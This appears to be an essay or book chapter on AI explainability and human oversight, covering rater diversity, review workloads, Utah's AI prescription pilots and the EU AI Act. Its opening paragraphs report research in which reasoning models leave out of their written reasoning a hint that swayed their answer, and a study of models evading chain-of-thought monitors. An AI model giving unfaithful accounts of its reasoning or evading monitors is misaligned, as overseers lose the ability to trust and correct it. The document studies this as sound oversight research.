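Chatbots can also write out reasons for their answers. In his lecture notes *Responsible AI by Design*, Rudzicz (2025) distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect what produced the output, from plausible ones, which only sound right. He warns against treating explanations as a "magic truth serum" for language models.

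*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how faithful this written reasoning is. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

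These models are old now, and they could often answer the questions without much reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, looked at harder tasks and found that when a model has to work through a problem in writing to solve it, the writing is much more likely to reveal what it is doing. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to how a model solved a long engineering problem than to why it rejected a loan application, which it could do in one step. To test for bias, a bank that used a chatbot for loan applications would do better to change the applicant's name and see whether the answer changed than to ask the chatbot for its reasons.

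Other researchers study the model's internal computation directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features representing Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This is stronger evidence than an attribution score, because the researchers changed the step they had identified and got the answer they predicted.

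They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This explanation was plausible but did not match the calculation they had found.

The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts researchers tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model did. Duke's phrase "impossible to decipher" was close to the truth for the large language models she had in mind in 2023. By 2025 researchers could decipher some of their outputs, but a bank that must give every rejected applicant an explanation can't rely on this method.

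## Human-in-the-loop: what raters and reviewers can catch

People can judge whether a model's answer is good even when nobody can explain how the model reached it. Duke opens her chapter on the subject, available from O'Reilly, by saying that involving people can avoid some of the dangers of AI, and that she will look at different ways they can review the machine learning workflow.

Both case studies in Duke's contents list are about labelling toxic comments. She says much less about reviewing decisions. She advised Future Medicine's readers to bring healthcare professionals into the loop but didn't say what a doctor should check or when.

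### How a model learns from raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Duke recommends considering, usually works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. Raters do this many thousands of times.
2. Engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in a way that predicts the raters' choices.
3. They adjust the first model so that it writes answers with high scores.

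In the standard version, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores a and b, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer an answer with a joke about an ethnic group and 20% prefer a plain answer. The answer with the joke scores about 1.4 points higher, and step three pushes the model towards it for every user. The scores don't show whether the 20% had an unusual sense of humour or belonged to the group the joke was about.

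### The Jigsaw study of rater diversity

Duke's case study on rater diversity is almost certainly based on *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022). Two of her headings, "Task Design" and "Measures", match the paper's. The researchers worked at Google and at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective.

A contractor recruited three pools of US raters aged 18 to 35. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and one, the control pool, as neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments, which produced 382,500 sets of ratings. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans and a third mentioned LGBTQ people. The raters scored toxicity from −2 (very toxic) to 1 (not toxic) and also marked identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats.

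The table gives the control pool's odds of applying each label, divided by the other pool's odds. A figure below 1 means the control pool was less likely to apply the label.

| Label | Control vs African American pool | Control vs LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.986 (not statistically significant) | 0.957 |
| Identity attack | 0.942 | 0.905 |
| Insult | 1.066 | 0.930 |
| Profanity | 0.954 | 0.957 |
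| Threat | 0.714 | 0.820 |

Most of these differences are small, partly because the pools disagreed in both directions, so a company that looked only at the averages might miss that its choice of raters matters. On about 12% of comments, each specialised pool's average toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least a full point. Of those comments, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly.

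One commenter said that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called the comment toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another commenter wrote, "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control raters called that toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. A filter trained only on the control pool would tend to let the first comment through and delete the second.

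### How a vote erases a minority

A diverse pool of raters doesn't solve this if the company takes a majority vote. Suppose one of five raters is African American and recognises a phrase in a comment as an insult, while the other four see nothing wrong with it. The comment goes into the training data as "not toxic", just as if all five had found it harmless.

Goyal and colleagues put the African American share of the US population at 13.4%. If a company drew panels of five at random from that population, 49% of them would have no African American member and only 2% would have three or more. An insult that only African American raters recognised would therefore get the right label by majority vote about one time in 50, even though the rater pool matched the US population. Duke's advice to use diverse annotators also needs to cover how to combine their answers.

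One way to handle disagreement among raters is to keep it in the training data. Goyal and colleagues trained their models on the fraction of raters who called a comment toxic, so one objection among five raters counts as 0.2 instead of being discarded. Another is "jury learning", described by Stanford HAI, in which moderators choose the mix of raters whose views a model should reflect. In a test, the juries that moderators chose were more diverse than the full set of annotators, and 14% of the decisions about toxicity changed.

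It is less clear that specialised raters produce a better classifier. Goyal and colleagues trained one model on each pool's ratings and measured how often it gave a toxic comment a higher toxicity score than a harmless one. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech, the model trained on LGBTQ raters did so 79% of the time, the control model 75% and the model trained on African American raters 71%. On ordinary news comments the order reversed, with the LGBTQ model last at 87%. But general raters labelled those news comments, so a model that departed from their judgments would score lower even where it was right.

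Specialised pools also make Duke's concern about raters' pay and mental health more pressing, because the raters have to read attacks on groups they belong to. The contractor assured Goyal and colleagues that it paid at least the minimum wage. The researchers offered raters a chatroom for support and limited comments that Perspective scored above 0.6 for toxicity to 30% of the total. The limit was sensible, but it relied on the kind of classifier they were trying to improve. Perspective gave the comment about the black killer only 0.38, so it would not have counted towards the limit.

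### The workload of decision review

Decision review continues for as long as people use the system, whereas annotation can stop once a team has enough labels. Checking 10,000 outputs a day for 30 seconds each takes 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours. If each reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, a company needs 14 of them. Thirty seconds may be enough to check a short comment, but it would not have been enough to look up the cases in the New York lawyers' brief.

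Suppose 100 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers notice 70% of the errors they see. They will miss 30 errors even if they review every output. If the company has time to check only 1,000 outputs a day, a random sample will contain about ten errors, and reviewers will catch about seven. If they instead check the 1,000 outputs with the lowest confidence scores, and these contain 50 of the errors, they will catch 35 for the same work. The company should still check some outputs at random, because otherwise nobody would review the errors with high confidence scores.

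### Utah's AI prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows a regulator relaxing review in stages. The state approved what Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes as the first such programme. It lets an app from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the app analyses photos of the patient's face and scores the severity of the acne, and that patients with severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. The company's plan, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), has three stages:

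| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (at least four weeks) | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 (at least eight weeks) | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

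To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. This is much better than just promising human oversight, because the company has to earn each reduction in review. However, 100 patients are too few to show much about rare harms. If none of them has a serious reaction, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as about 0.6%.

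The 10% sample is more likely to catch repeated faults than isolated ones. Suppose the app writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong in a way that causes no obvious side effect. There is about a 35% chance that the month's sample contains none of the ten, but only a 4% chance of missing them all three months in a row. Reviewers would probably find the fault within three months, but some patients would already have used the wrong cream.

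Agreement is also a flawed measure because the doctors in stage 1 are approving a prescription the app has already written, and they may accept one they would not have chosen themselves. A stricter test would compare the app's prescriptions with ones that some of the doctors write from the photos and questionnaire alone.

Descriptions of oversight can be confusing, as in Utah's earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctors were still reviewing cases during the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, but Fortune (2026) reported that the pilot gave an AI clinical authority "without human oversight". In the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the doctors worked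 for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. Even so, the 9% disagreement rate suggests that the doctors were not simply approving everything.

Drug Topics (2026) reports that in later phases the AI will decide alone, but a Doctronic doctor will still appear as the prescriber. Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a machine's failure as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Doctronic has accepted that it is liable as well as its doctors. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), deals with the problem more directly by forbidding the company to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

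### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. Course slides from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) describe an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people saw a table that gave a company's emissions as 533. They then read that, according to the AI, the figure was 523, and had to say whether this was correct. Anyone who compared the numbers could see the mistake, but the slides report that showing people a suggested answer can introduce automation bias. The finding also applies to annotation, since many companies save money by having raters check an AI's labels instead of writing their own.

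Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined more than 40 such policies. He argued that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He wanted institutions that plan to adopt an algorithm to first justify using one at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works.

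Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or machines should decide, but they agree that regulators often add people carelessly. They call the assumption that a person will supply whatever the machine lacks the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Combining the two creates new problems, such as a reviewer becoming bored after approving 400 correct outputs in a row.

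Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide what the human reviewer is for. They might correct errors, take responsibility, slow a process down or treat the affected person with dignity. A bank employee with 30 seconds per case may be able to give a rejected applicant a courteous hearing but not to find errors in the model.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) is the broadest test of these worries, pooling 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved a lot since. If the pattern still holds, a reviewer's changes would now lower average accuracy on more tasks.

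That is a stronger argument against asking reviewers to second-guess every output than against using review as a safeguard. For example, a doctor who wrongly changes three harmless prescriptions but stops a dangerous one makes the system less accurate but possibly safer.

### Whether explanations help the reviewer

Duke recommends both explainability tools and human oversight, but explanations may not help reviewers catch more errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit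 from explanations across the experiments they pooled.

This is consistent with the husky experiment, in which students lost confidence in a classifier after seeing that it relied on snow. The students were judging a whole model with an obvious fault, whereas a reviewer judges one case at a time, and an explanation such as "low income, high debt" sounds reasonable even when the loan should have been approved. Explanations are more useful when the reviewer can check them. A chatbot's account of why a precedent applied would not have helped the New York lawyers much, but trying to follow a link to the judgment would have shown them that it didn't exist.

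In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. Most said no, arguing that a reviewer who can't tell why a system made a recommendation is likely to rubber-stamp it. They are right that oversight can't replace explainability, but Bansal and colleagues' results show that a reviewer who has an explanation may rubber-stamp the recommendation too.

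### Giving reviewers a real chance

Defenders of human oversight can reply that many reviewers fail because companies give them too little training, time or authority. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses part of this. The makers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
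- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system

For some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A second check could have helped Robert Williams, if the second reviewer had not simply trusted the first or the machine. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors will together miss 9% if their mistakes are independent, but close to 30% if both defer to the same recommendation.

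Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Like the documentation duties, these rules will not apply before December 2027. Neither article specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch.

In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Johann Laux, who studies oversight at the University of Oxford, warns that a company could hand an employee two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad, then tick a box to say it has instructed her. He would test whether she can do the job. The company could slip 50 known errors into a month's cases and count how many she stops. Laux concedes that such testing is slow and expensive, but without it a company may do harm by advertising its oversight, because people trust a system more when they hear that a human is in the loop.

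Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the “Human in the Loop”*, object to relying on a single reviewer. They want several people, including those a system is most likely to harm, to question it and have the power to pause it. Their argument resembles the case for specialised rater pools, since people outside a group may not recognise harm to it. Styles's organisation, Measure, has consulted about 409 residents of Austin, Texas, on the city's AI policy and is now trying the approach with 13 community groups, but that trial has no results yet.

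### Agents and the reviewer's own skill

AI agents make review harder because a single task can involve hundreds of actions, some of which take effect immediately. Laux describes people moving from "in the loop", where they approve each recommendation, to "on the loop", where they watch a system that acts by itself. The activity logs that Duke recommends make this monitoring possible, but someone has to read them. An agent that takes 200 actions on each of 50 tasks a day produces the same 10,000 items as before. A company could require approval only for actions it can't undo, such as payments and emails, and review a sample of the rest.

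In the AI Made Simple interview (probably from early 2026, since she calls the agent OpenClaw "very recent"), Duke adds that people who rely on AI may lose the ability to do without it. She noticed herself getting lazy about writing and cut back on her use of AI. She still uses it for research but checks its references.

Duke also says that an MIT study found a 45% decline in cognition among heavy ChatGPT users. She probably means *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), which recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions during the task, but this is not evidence of a lasting decline.

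A study of Polish doctors supports her worry better. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so something else at the clinics may have caused the drop. If the tool did cause it, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes should have them do some of the work without it.
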